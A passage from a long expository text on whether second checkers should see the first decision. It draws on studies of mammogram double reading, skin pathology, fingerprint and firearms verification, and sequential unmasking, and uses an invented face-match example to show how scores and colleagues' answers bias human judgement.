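Averages for a whole programme can hide large differences between pairs of readers. De Vries and colleagues examined 83,265 Scottish cases that 11 readers had assessed between 2015 and 2020. Second readers who chose to look at the first opinion also saw whose it was. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. They counted the same two readers as a separate pair when they swapped roles, which gave 81 pairs. Scores averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96.

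Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The difference in years of experience accounted for about 16% of the variation in agreement between pairs. Among the ten readers with enough data for a comparison, four agreed with the same partners at different rates depending on whether they read first or second. This is hard to explain if everyone stayed blind, because reading order should not affect how often two people agree when each judges alone.

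The records do not show which readers opened the first opinion, so they cannot show how strongly it influenced those who did. A few readers may have looked at it and nearly always followed it, or most may have looked and followed it only occasionally. An inexperienced reader who defers to an experienced one may also be reasoning well, as Lind was when she followed Reyes. If a check has to be open, the Scottish results support having the less experienced person go first.

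De Vries and colleagues found no significant link between a pair's agreement and its rates of recall or cancer detection. This is weak evidence that copying does no harm, because the study included 712 cancers, an average of about nine per pair, and some pairs had read little more than a hundred cases together. The researchers also had no data on interval cancers, so they could not count the cancers that both readers missed.

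The only clear effect was on the arbitrator's workload. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. If the extra agreement came from copying, however, those are cases in which a useful doubt was lost. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could start as open second readers to learn from their colleagues. They could learn much the same by seeing the first reader's decision after recording their own, and the service would keep an independent reading.

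### A randomised trial in skin pathology

None of these screening studies randomly assigned which readers would see an earlier opinion. A trial led by Joann Elmore of the University of California, Los Angeles, did, but it concerned the diagnosis of skin biopsies. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples, each interpreted a set of 18 biopsies in two phases. The researchers measured how far an earlier diagnosis, made by another dermatopathologist and not by software, changed their answers. HealthDay (2022) reports that the trial had 149 participants and 5,322 interpretations.

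Participants tended to shift their diagnoses towards the severity of the earlier one, whether it was more severe or milder. Earlier diagnoses also led participants from correct answers to wrong ones, according to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022). Because the study used random assignment, differences between hospitals or staff, the main weakness of the English study, are an unlikely explanation. But the participants were working on study cases, so the effect may be larger or smaller when a patient is waiting for the result.

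Most of the dermatopathologists said they preferred to receive the earlier diagnosis when giving a second opinion. Some said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, yet their answers shifted much as everyone else's did. An organisation that asks its second checkers whether they follow the first decision is therefore unlikely to get a reliable answer.

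## Whether to show the first decision: evidence from forensic laboratories

A forensic examiner usually starts with a candidate, such as a suspect's fingerprint or gun, and decides whether it matches a mark from the crime. Software often supplies the candidate. This task is closer to Lind's than a radiologist's is, because a radiologist searches a whole image for a tumour that is probably not there. But forensic laboratories have no equivalent of the interval cancer, so they seldom learn which of their conclusions were wrong. The evidence about their second checks comes from errors that happened to be discovered, real cases where the true answer is unknown, and tests where researchers know the answer.

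Fingerprint examiners work in four steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification (ACE-V). The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes how the FBI's laboratory carries them out. In analysis, the examiner decides whether the mark from the crime scene, known as a latent print, has enough reliable detail to support a conclusion. In comparison, she checks whether its ridges run, end and split in the same places as those in a known print, one taken from a person under controlled conditions. In evaluation, she chooses between identification (same source), exclusion (different sources) and inconclusive. In verification, a second examiner repeats the first three steps.

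The FBI required a second examiner to verify every identification, but ordinary verification of exclusions and inconclusive results was optional. The second examiner received the first examiner's paperwork along with clean photographs, so he knew the first examiner's conclusion and which finger to look at. This is open verification, and the FBI was using a looser form of it when it made its best-known fingerprint error.

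### The Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police sent the FBI images of a latent print from a plastic bag that held detonators. An FBI examiner named Green marked seven features of the print and searched a database of fingerprints from more than 47 million people. The software's list of candidates included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and Green identified him as the source of the print. John Massey, a retired examiner working under contract, verified the identification. The unit's chief, Michael Wieners, then reviewed it and agreed.

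In April the Spanish police reported that they disagreed. The FBI's laboratory told its own counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident", and agents arrested Mayfield in May. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert chosen by Mayfield's lawyers, also attributed the print to Mayfield. The Spanish police then identified an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source, and the FBI withdrew its conclusion. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody.

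According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the software had worked as designed. It looks for the prints most similar to the latent print, and in a database of that size the closest wrong print can be very similar. Up to ten features of the latent print corresponded in position to features on both men's fingers. Ken Smith, an examiner with 14 years on a certification board, told the investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in that time, all but one involving a candidate from a computer search.

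People still disagree about whether open verification contributed to the error. Seven outside experts convened by the FBI soon afterward concluded that knowledge of Green's answer had "tainted" the later examinations. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence for this. Massey had waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, he did not depend on Green for work or promotion, and colleagues said he would not let another examiner's answer sway him. The investigators also considered Moses's mistake important because he had no reason to avoid contradicting the FBI.

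Moses's mistake shows that an examiner could make this error without any pressure from colleagues, but not that an examiner who had never heard of the FBI's conclusion would have made it. Moses knew of that conclusion because the court had appointed him to review it, and he later described how his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" once he had found eight corresponding features.

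Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review, and that he had looked over their results without fully examining the print. He was not the formal verifier, so his admission is little evidence of how Massey worked. But a count of names would have shown three examiners in agreement when at most two had examined the print in full. Nobody can now establish how closely Massey looked, because he declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning, which FBI policy did not require.

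Examiners told the Inspector General that verifiers very rarely refused to confirm an identification. Wieners had not had to settle any such dispute since he became chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The investigators thought this near-perfect agreement could mean that the first examiners were careful because they knew someone would check their work, or that the verifiers were not screening out errors.

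### How often a different examiner repeats an error

Because of the error, an FBI review committee recommended testing examiners' accuracy, which the laboratory then did with the research organisation Noblis. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs for which the researchers knew whether both prints came from the same person. Database search software helped select difficult pairs from different people, but the examiners saw only the images.

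The examiners made a false identification in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same source, and 85% of the examiners made this error at least once.

No two examiners made the same false identification. Other participants gave 143 answers on the six pairs involved, all exclusions or inconclusives. Ulery and colleagues inferred that routine blind verification would have caught all six errors. The inference is sound for those pairs, but six are too few to rule out an occasional pair like Mayfield's and Daoud's prints that would mislead several good examiners.

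Examiners' wrong exclusions overlapped more. One known print was so distorted that 15 of 18 examiners excluded the right finger and nobody identified it. A follow-up study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), estimated that a different examiner would repeat 19% of wrong exclusions and so catch 81%. That corresponds to a correlation r of 0.1 to 0.15, far below the roughly 0.5 for the Dutch mammogram readers. The researchers also gave 72 examiners some of the same pairs again after seven months, without telling them the pairs were repeats. The examiners caught 70% of their own wrong exclusions, so many of these errors were lapses or borderline calls, not fixed misreadings.

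"Caught" is generous here, because it covers any answer other than a second exclusion. Of the 226 wrong exclusions that examiners saw again, they repeated 68, called 97 inconclusive, judged the latent print useless in 14 and identified the right finger in only 47. A second examiner who answers "inconclusive" has raised a useful doubt, but the laboratory still has to act on it.

Professional guidelines at the time required a second examiner to verify only identifications, so wrong exclusions could go unchecked. Ulery and colleagues estimated that blind verification of every exclusion would have cut the rate of wrong exclusions among the retested examiners from 8.8% to 1.7%. The equivalent for a police force that uses face-recognition software would be to have a second officer check the candidates the first officer rejected.

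All these figures come from pairing up answers that people gave separately. Ulery and colleagues call this "analogous to blind verification", but it differs from real verification in several ways. Participants knew they were taking part in a test. They were not checking a colleague's work, and they could not take less care in the expectation that a colleague would check theirs. They also came from many organisations, so they probably shared fewer habits than two colleagues in one laboratory. The study had no open condition, so it does not show how many of the six false identifications a verifier who knew the first answer would have caught.

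### Open verifiers in Miami-Dade

*Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014), a study by the Miami-Dade police, included people checking other people's conclusions. It tested 109 examiners from 76 agencies on 80 latent prints from volunteers, and no software proposed candidates. The examiners first compared each latent print with the prints of three people. They made 42 false identifications, a rate of 3.0%, and wrongly excluded the source in 7.5% of cases.

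The researchers then sent some of these conclusions to other participants. Each verifier was told which finger or palm an earlier examiner had identified and could agree, disagree or answer "inconclusive". This was open verification, although Pacheco and colleagues describe the condition as unbiased. Fourteen verifiers received 17 of the false identifications and agreed with none of them. Verifiers agreed with 94.2% of the correct identifications.

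This is the best result for open verification in the forensic literature discussed here, though it rests on few cases. Even if verifiers confirmed 16% of false identifications in the long run, they would reject 17 in a row about one time in twenty. The researchers also thought many of the 42 errors looked clerical, though they could not be certain. Almost any verifier will notice if an examiner has written down the wrong finger. But some of the errors must have been real misjudgements, because examiners who unknowingly received their own false identifications to verify confirmed 31% of them.

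An open check might work in this field partly because examiners are supposed to identify a print only if they would not expect to see so much agreement between prints from different people. When Lind had to be 95% sure before approving a match, her answer still depended on what she saw, even though she knew what Reyes had decided.

In another condition, the researchers showed verifiers two earlier conclusions and asked for a second verification. The verifiers agreed with 3.5% of other examiners' false identifications, but with only 73.0% of the correct ones. Agreement with correct identifications fell, though it should have risen if seeing two earlier answers simply made verifiers more likely to agree. The two conditions used different sets of latent prints, which may explain the drop. No verifier in either condition worked blind, so the study cannot show whether blind verifiers would have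 done better.

### Blind and open review of firearms cases

Firearms examiners use a microscope to compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, know of only one empirical study of verification in this field. In that Dutch study, Mattijssen and colleagues (2020) compared blind and open review in real casework.

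According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, second examiners disagreed with 12.5% of the proposed conclusions when they knew the first examiner's conclusion and with 42.3% when they did not. Disagreement was more than three times as frequent under blind review.

The examiners also differed in status, since some had permission to testify in court and others did not. Scurich and Albright report that the gap between blind and open review was wider when the first examiner had the higher status. When examiners discussed a disagreement, the odds that a proposed conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times as high if it came from a higher-status examiner. A blind check can therefore reveal a junior examiner's doubt that is then dropped in discussion.

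These results are good evidence that knowing the first conclusion makes examiners agree more. They do not show whether blind review is more accurate, because the cases were real and nobody knew the true answers. Blind examiners may have caught errors in some of the 30 missing disagreements and disputed correct conclusions in others. The examiners were also judging how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion, so two of them could disagree about that strength while both believing that the same gun had fired the bullets.

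### Two errors that open verifiers confirmed

In 2023 a commercial testing company, Collaborative Testing Services, sent firearms examiners a test in which they had to decide whether a particular gun had fired any of four bullets. It had fired none of them. Three came from a second gun, and the fourth from a different type of gun. For the three bullets from the second gun, 19.2% of answers were false identifications and about half were inconclusive.

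One examiner who made a false identification reported that a colleague had verified it "independently, but not blinded" and had agreed without discussion. If the colleague had worked blind and been as error-prone as the average participant, he would have had about a one-in-five chance of repeating the mistake. That estimate is rough because some sets of bullets carried clearer marks than others, and both examiners would have examined the same set. Scurich and Albright treat the episode as an example of how open verification reinforces errors. But it is only one case, and the results would not include any errors that open verifiers stopped before laboratories submitted their answers.

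The second error occurred in real work in 2024, when three examiners at the Rhode Island state crime laboratory concluded that cartridge cases from a crime scene matched a particular gun. An outside expert found that the cartridge cases differed in class characteristics, the features that all guns of one design share, so the match was impossible. In Scientific American's *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure*, Scurich argues that once the first examiner had declared a match, the others expected one and overlooked the difference.

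That may well be right, but expectations about a colleague's answer cannot explain the first examiner's error, and one of the three examined the items twice and missed the difference both times. If the laboratory's training had a gap, all three could have given the same answers even when working blind. However, 98% of participants in the 2023 test correctly excluded the bullet from a different type of gun. If the Rhode Island comparison was about as easy, a blind examiner from another laboratory would very probably have caught the error.

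### Whether to abandon open verification

Scurich and Albright see no legitimate reason for verification that isn't blind, and want laboratories to give up open verification entirely. They argue that a verifier who knows the first decision is no longer an independent check, but that a court will still take her agreement as support for it. On this view, open verification is worse than useless because it raises confidence in the decision without adding information.

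Their stronger argument is about confidence. A jury that hears two examiners' names can put too much trust in a match, just as Reyes and Lind's supervisor could. According to Scientific American, a prominent firearms examiner testified in 2023 that in more than 50 years he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first. If second examiners never disagree, their agreement is very weak evidence for a court.

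Less evidence supports the claim that open verification reinforces errors instead of correcting them. That evidence comes mainly from individual failures, which come to light because the check did not work. The Miami-Dade verifiers knew the first answer and still rejected all 17 false identifications they received.

OSAC is more cautious and, in its 2025 statement of research needs, considers it unclear whether blind verification of fingerprints is more accurate than open verification. It found no complete, well-designed and published study of the relative costs and benefits, and it acknowledges that its own documents recommend blind verification in some circumstances without supporting data. It cites a 2009 experiment by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim that tested for contextual bias during verification, but evidently did not think the experiment settled the comparison. A more direct study,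 by Grilli, Heinrich and Black, remained unpublished and would have left some of the questions open.

Both sides accept that the accuracy studies have not been done, and Scurich and Albright call for research on whether blind verification works. They differ over what laboratories should do in the meantime. Scurich and Albright think the known effect on agreement is reason enough to stop showing the first decision. OSAC wants to know how much accuracy blind verification adds, so that each laboratory can decide whether the gain justifies the extra work. An organisation that mainly wants its second signature to represent an independent judgement has good reason to follow Scurich and Albright, while one that mainly wants fewer errors on a fixed budget has good reason to ask OSAC's question.

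*A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications* (Wortman, 2018) describes six months in which fingerprint examiners at the US Army's criminal investigation laboratory blind-verified every comparison conclusion in live cases. The verifier received only the latent prints and the known prints, and did not know the first examiner's conclusion or markings, whether the known prints came from a database search, or whether they belonged to a victim or a suspect. The verifier could ask about relevant facts, such as the surface the print was on. The two examiners then compared conclusions, and the laboratory recorded how often they conflicted and how long verification took. This design is suited to measuring the burden of blind verification, but like the Dutch study it used real cases, so the number of conflicts cannot show which examiner was right.

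Laboratories can also blind only a sample of their cases. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that the firearms section of the Houston Forensic Science Center started doing this in November 2015, at a rate of one case a month. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that eight of the first 40 cases led to a discussion because the examiners had reached different conclusions. They settled all eight without a third examiner. Given the Dutch findings on rank, knowing which examiners changed their minds would be useful.

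### How blinding leaks

As the face-match case showed, hiding the first decision does little if the second checker receives only matches. Ulery and colleagues therefore recommend giving blind verifiers cases with a mix of first conclusions.

If the second checker gets only a few cases that the first checker rejected, her own impression may still not affect her answer. In the face-match example, half of the software's candidates are the right man, Reyes is right 90% of the time, and Lind is right 80% of the time. If the coordinator hides Reyes's answers but Reyes approved nine in ten of the files that reach Lind, about 82% of her files will show the right man. When two faces look different to her, there is still a 53% chance that they are the same person, so "same person" is her best answer whatever she sees. She has as much reason to follow Reyes as if she had read his form. With these numbers,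 her own impression could change her answer only if Reyes had rejected more than an eighth of her files.

The FBI faced this problem in practice when it introduced blind verification after the Mayfield case. An internal review team proposed adding decoy prints to the files, with difficult non-identifications in up to 10% of them. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reports that staff tried to build the decoys and found the work slow and difficult. The laboratory instead chose to blind-verify cases like Mayfield's, in which only one latent print had led to a conclusion, whether that was an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive. This rule directs blind verification to the cases where the laboratory thinks the risk of error is highest, and it gives verifiers a mix of answers from real casework.

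The FBI also made several smaller changes to keep information from the blind verifier. A supervisor now chose the verifier, whereas examiners could pick their own before the Mayfield error. The verifier came from a different team and so was less likely to have overheard talk about the case. He received a single unmarked photograph of the latent print, because the number of copies could reveal that the first examiner had made an identification. He also received ordinary photographs of the known prints instead of images from the database screen, which would have shown that the software had proposed the match.

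Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the first conclusion from a blind file. That is encouraging, but people are poor judges of what influences them, like the dermatopathologists who followed earlier diagnoses and denied it. A laboratory could test its blinding by asking verifiers to guess the first examiner's conclusion in writing before they open the images. If they are right more often than they would be by always naming the most common conclusion, something in the file or the routine reveals the first conclusion.

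## How to order the information a checker receives

A second checker who doesn't know the first decision can still be biased by other material in her file. If Lind opens the security still and the custody photograph side by side, she may mistake a blurred patch in the still for a scar because the photograph shows one there. If Reyes did the same, both officers could report the same false resemblance without having spoken to each other.

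Linear sequential unmasking is meant to keep comparison material from influencing how an examiner reads the evidence. She records what the evidence shows before she sees the material she will compare it with, and rules limit how far she can change that record afterwards. The procedure orders the information within one person's examination. It does not provide a second check or, by itself, hide a colleague's decision, so a designer has to combine it with blind or open verification.

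### From the evidence to the suspect

The idea began with DNA. A crime-scene sample may contain very little DNA, or a mixture from several people, and the analyst has to judge which alleles (variants at particular places in the genome) are really present. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may accept a doubtful allele because the suspect has it, or blame the test when one of the suspect's alleles is missing. To avoid this, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed that a case manager who knows the case should decide what to test, while a separate analyst interprets the results in a fixed order:

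1. The analyst examines the crime-scene sample alone. She records its alleles, the number of people who contributed to it and the chance that the test failed to detect some alleles. She also lists the alleles that would include or exclude someone as a contributor.
2. She sees the profile of anyone whose DNA she expects to find, such as the victim of a sexual assault. She works out what the unknown person contributed and updates her list.
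3. The laboratory calculates how common people who fit the list are in the relevant populations, and records the result.
4. Only then does she compare the suspects' profiles with the list.

The calculation comes before the last step because an analyst who settled her list after seeing the suspect's profile could stretch it to fit him. The statistic would then no longer describe the risk that an innocent person fits by chance. Krane and colleagues pointed out that laboratories already work in this order when they have no suspect and search a database, so it is feasible.

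The same order suits other kinds of evidence. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, recommends asking a witness viewing security footage whether she recognises anyone, not whether she recognises a named man. He also wants jurors to hear a recording before they read the transcript. Someone checking an automated transcript could likewise listen to a difficult passage before reading the software's version.

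### How far the first record may change

Under the 2008 procedure, examiners could revise their first record as much as they liked if they documented the changes. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) considered this too loose, because documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They also thought a ban on changes would go too far, since a suspect's print can alert an examiner to a real feature she overlooked. They proposed allowing limited changes, and added "linear" to the procedure's name because the examiner reasons from the evidence to the suspect, not the other way round.

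One option is to limit how many changes an examiner may make, or how much of the original analysis they may alter. This is easy to enforce, but it treats trivial and decisive corrections alike. Another option is to let examiners add features but not delete them. This keeps inconvenient observations on the record, but examiners can still "find" a feature in the evidence after seeing it in the suspect's print, which is the change most likely to produce a false match.

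The third option limits revisions according to the examiner's confidence, which puts scrutiny where it is most useful. The examiner rates each observation as she makes it, for example green for certain, yellow for low certainty and red for questionable. She can revise a tentative observation fairly freely. If she wants to change one she called certain, the laboratory can require a blind review by another examiner or forbid the change. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study in which an examiner who made a false identification had made substantive revisions after seeing the reference print.

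Confidence ratings can also flag a difficult print early. If an examiner has marked most of a print as doubtful, the laboratory could ask several examiners to assess it separately and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's print. But examiners rate their own confidence, and one who marks everything as doubtful remains free to revise all of it. A laboratory that adopts this rule should compare ratings between examiners.

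### Which information comes first

The first two versions assume that an examiner compares a trace with a reference sample, but pathologists and crime-scene investigators often don't have both to compare. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, for expert decisions of any kind. It is also meant to reduce "noise", which is inconsistency that occurs even without bias, either between examiners or between one examiner's answers on different days.

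As Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, explain, the expanded version ranks each piece of information by three criteria:

- Biasing power is how strongly the information inclines an examiner towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on the beliefs, feelings or knowledge of the person reading it.
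- Relevance is how essential it is to the task.

Examiners start with information that is relevant, objective and unlikely to bias them. Irrelevant information should stay out of the file. The criteria can conflict, most obviously for a suspect's fingerprint. The examiner needs it to make the comparison, but she sees it late because it is strongly biasing.

To help laboratories apply the criteria, Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed a worksheet. The user names a piece of information and its source, then gives it three ratings from 1 to 5. The scales run from good to bad, so the user rates subjectivity and irrelevance instead of objectivity and relevance. She explains the ratings and writes down how she will limit the information's influence, for instance by leaving it until later. The designers suggest these starting values, among others:

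| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, compared directly with it | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings and other output from a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision about the same material | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

These numbers are judgements informed by published experiments, and the designers expect them to vary from case to case. Laboratories may also set a cut-off above which examiners never see an item, but the paper does not specify what it should be.

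For the database search, Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that one analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. A second analyst then compares the shuffled candidates with the print, and sees the rankings and similarity scores only after her initial analysis. If they change her mind, she has to document and justify the change.

A colleague's decision gets the worst possible rating for relevance, on the grounds that a verifier should give an opinion of her own. This is consistent with the arithmetic for Reyes and Lind, in which his answer was better evidence than her impression. His answer helps the force decide whether the two images show the same man, but it doesn't help Lind report what she can see in them. If the force wants both the decision and her report, it should collect her report first and show her his answer afterwards.

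### A worked log for the face match

Suppose the force sets Lind's screen to show one item at a time and lock each entry before the next item appears. She describes the still, then sees the custody photograph and answers. Next she sees the software's score, and then Reyes's answer and reasons. The score comes before Reyes's form because, by the worksheet's ratings, a machine's ranking is less irrelevant than a colleague's decision. Showing them separately also lets a supervisor see which one changed her answer. Either could change it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) found that even random scores influenced how similar two faces looked to people.

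In this invented log, Lind starts with a firm observation and later withdraws it:

| Entry | Item released | What Lind records | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Security still | The earlobe is joined to the cheek. | High |
| 1b | None | A short line crosses the left eyebrow, perhaps a scar. | Low |
| 2 | Custody photograph | The earlobe hangs free. There is a scar in the left eyebrow. Answer: "different people". | Medium |
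| 3 | Score of 0.91 | No change. | Medium |
| 4 | Reyes's answer, "same person", and his notes | Reyes wrote that image compression had smeared the edge of the ear. I enlarged the still and agree. I withdraw entry 1a. Answer: "cannot tell". | Low |

Lind has withdrawn an observation she made with high confidence, so under the confidence rule the force sends the still, without the photograph, to a third officer and asks him to describe the ear. If he also sees a joined earlobe, Reyes may have talked Lind out of a correct observation. If he cannot make out the lobe, Lind was probably right to withdraw it. Describing the ear takes him less time than repeating the whole check.

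The locked answer in entry 2 records her independent judgement. With the accuracy assumed earlier for the two officers, her most probable answer after reading Reyes's form always matches his, so a supervisor who reads only the last line of each log may learn nothing from her.

Lind's locked answers still show which approvals she supported on her own and which she doubted. Those she supported are right 97% of the time, compared with only 69% for those she doubted. A force that overwrites her locked answer with the final one can no longer tell the two groups apart, and so loses most of the benefit of keeping her blind at the start.

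### What experiments have tested

Researchers proposed the procedure before anyone had shown that it worked. In a comment on the 2008 letter, the biologist Jeffrey Wells objected that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysis, so nobody would know whether the new policy had done any good. Krane and colleagues agreed that the field needed research, but replied that it would be foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to a tendency psychologists had found in many other settings.

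Another commentator, Brent Ostrum, reviewed the forensic studies behind that reply and found that they offered limited evidence. Four tested only students. The two that tested qualified fingerprint examiners had five and six participants, and context mostly shifted the examiners' answers towards exclusion rather than a false match.

The evidence that context can sway examiners has grown since then. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list studies from 16 forensic fields, and many of the studies involved working experts. Wells's doubt about the remedy has been harder to answer.

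*Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, one with hypotheses and analysis rules fixed in advance. The researchers gave 308 people a fictitious case of a man imprisoned for rape, and the participants filled in a short statistical scale that predicts reoffending. Most had no experience of such work. The researchers told everyone that the scale's result was a below-average risk, though no software proposed an answer. The participants then decided how closely their own final assessment should follow that result.

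One group received only the information needed for the scale. A second group also received irrelevant case details before using the scale, and a third received them after using it but before giving a final assessment. The irrelevant details biased the final assessment, and their timing made no difference. The data were about 23 times as likely if the details caused bias as if they did not, and about 6 times as likely if sequencing did not help as if it did.

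A second preregistered experiment had a similar result. In *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 participants scored a victim's statement on four criteria and then judged its overall credibility. This experiment also involved no machine. Background information did not affect the criteria scores but strongly biased the overall judgement, whether participants received it before or after the scoring.

*Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) responds to Kukucka and Quigley-McBride's criticisms of the first experiment. The critics mainly objected that the expanded method would exclude irrelevant details, not postpone them. Oberlader and Verschuere answered that forensic psychologists have little guidance on which information to consider, and so probably often use irrelevant details. The critics also noted that real assessors never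 learn the correct score, and that the design could not show how people's judgements changed as they read. Oberlader and Verschuere accepted both limits. They had supplied the score so that all participants would start from the same point.

In a second check, as in these experiments, Lind sees influential information before giving her final answer. The experiments are therefore a good reason to expect that answer to be biased even if her first one was not. But in both experiments, people recorded only the individual parts of an assessment before the disclosure and gave their overall judgement after it. Neither experiment tested what happens when a checker must first commit to an overall answer and then justify any change. That might protect the final answer, or it might make people cling to a wrong first impression. Oberlader and Verschuere list the documentation of changes and the use of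 real experts among the elements that researchers still have to test.

Courts may trust the method before that evidence is available. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony when they heard that the expert had followed procedures to limit bias. If those procedures don't reduce bias in the final conclusion, the extra weight is undeserved.

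### Objections from practice

Some information has to be available from the start. The letter *Re: Letter to the Editor* (Freeman and Strömmer, 2021) discusses an example that Dror and Kukucka had raised. The pathologist who autopsied George Floyd, whom a police officer killed in Minneapolis in 2020, declined to watch the video of the events beforehand, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer considered this choice potentially disastrous. The autopsy found fentanyl and heart disease but no overt injury to the airway, so the body alone could suggest a cause of death other than the restraint that killed him. *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a later account of the expanded method, still uses a pathologist as its example of an expert who should begin with the body.

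Freeman and Strömmer want to keep the method but add a test for what to hide. The investigator imagines the same events with different people, such as a large man kneeling on the neck of a small, handcuffed woman, and asks whether the conclusion would change. If it would, the identities are biasing the result. A coordinator can apply the same kind of test to the face-match file. Lind's answer should stay the same if a trainee had signed the form instead of Reyes, so Reyes's name can stay hidden. Her answer might properly change if the camera had a lens that distorts faces, so she needs to know about the lens before she describes the still.

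The method's supporters accept exceptions of this kind. Krane and colleagues allowed that the surface on which a sample was found may determine how to extract the DNA. Guidance from the US Department of Justice gives the example of a fingerprint examiner who needs to know whether a surface was curved, because curvature can distort a print. Under the guidance, information is relevant if it helps the examiner draw an accurate conclusion from the physical evidence using an appropriate method of analysis.

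Examiners disagree about how to apply such a test. CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, reports a survey in which analysts from four disciplines classified 16 types of information as essential, irrelevant or worth reviewing if available. Of the 64 combinations of discipline and information type, the analysts agreed unanimously on 3 and directly contradicted each other on 45. More than three quarters of the analysts agreed on 36, so the disagreement often came from a minority. An organisation should still set the order once, in a written procedure, because examiners who decide for themselves will work from different information.

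The method also takes time. Dror and colleagues expected confidence ratings to need only "a bit more specification", but gave no measurements. *Contextual Information Management* (2018) describes a New Zealand agency that consulted its managers and forensic staff in depth to design a protocol for bloodstain analysis with as little disruption as possible. A log like Lind's would be excessive for a check that takes less than a minute, such as reading a mammogram. Locking one answer before disclosure would preserve the independent judgement, and the organisation could keep the full log for cases with serious consequences.

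Small laboratories may have nobody to spare as a case manager. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes the expanded method as effective at any point in an analyst's work, which suggests that an examiner could fill in the worksheet alone. But the examiner would have to read a confession to rate its biasing power. Organisations that check software output can solve this more easily, because the system that holds the score and the first checker's form can withhold both until the second checker has entered an answer.

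Quigley-McBride and colleagues write that more laboratories are using the method but few have published how they do it. One user, the forensic scientist Langenburg, has written about it from an examiner's perspective. He was also the lead author of a 2014 paper that played down the danger of bias in casework. In *Do observer effects matter*, critics replied that the paper's scoring was subjective and that it had not sorted cases by the conditions in which bias is most likely, which are expectation, desire and ambiguous evidence. Past cases are poor evidence on this question because their true answers are usually unknown. A laboratory that already uses the method could learn more by giving its examiners test items with known answers, presenting the information in sequence for some and all at once for others, and comparing the locked and final conclusions.

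## How to keep the machine's output from steering both checkers

As the face-match case showed, a software score can sway both officers even when neither can see the other's answer. If both make the same error as a result, it can be hard to notice.

In an invented example, the software gives a misleadingly high score to one in five of its wrong matches. An officer who sees the scores approves 40% of those and 2.5% of the other wrong matches, or 10% overall. If both officers see the scores and nothing else links their errors, they both approve 3.25% of wrong matches. If Lind works without the scores and approves 10% of wrong matches whatever their score, they both approve only 1%. Each officer misses 10% either way, so a supervisor who tests them one at a time won't notice the difference. The arithmetic is the same as for easy and hard items, except that here the force has made some items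 hard by displaying a score.

### Rankings, scores and background facts

In the best-known early experiment, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) slipped 3,680 lists of fingerprint database search results, containing 55,200 candidate prints, into the normal casework of 23 examiners. They put the matching print at or near the top of some lists and at or near the bottom of others, and left it out of the rest. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. When examiners identified the wrong print, it tended to be one near the top, even if the right one was further down. Position mattered most when examiners compared prints quickly, and the similarity scores made no difference. The experiment tested examiners individually, but its results suggest that two examiners working from the same ranked list would tend to make the same mistakes.

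*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, by Cecelia Stewart and Jeff Kukucka, tested how scores and background facts affect face recognition. In each of two tasks, 149 members of the public, recruited online, compared a face from a security camera with three candidates that software had supposedly found. The researchers had in fact picked lookalikes from the internet, so every candidate was presumably innocent.

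In one task, the candidates received scores of 98, 90 and 84 at random. Participants rated each candidate's similarity on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the candidate with the top score an average of 4.2, compared with 3.6 for the middle score and 3.2 for the lowest. But the scores did not affect whom they identified. Of the 110 people who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate.

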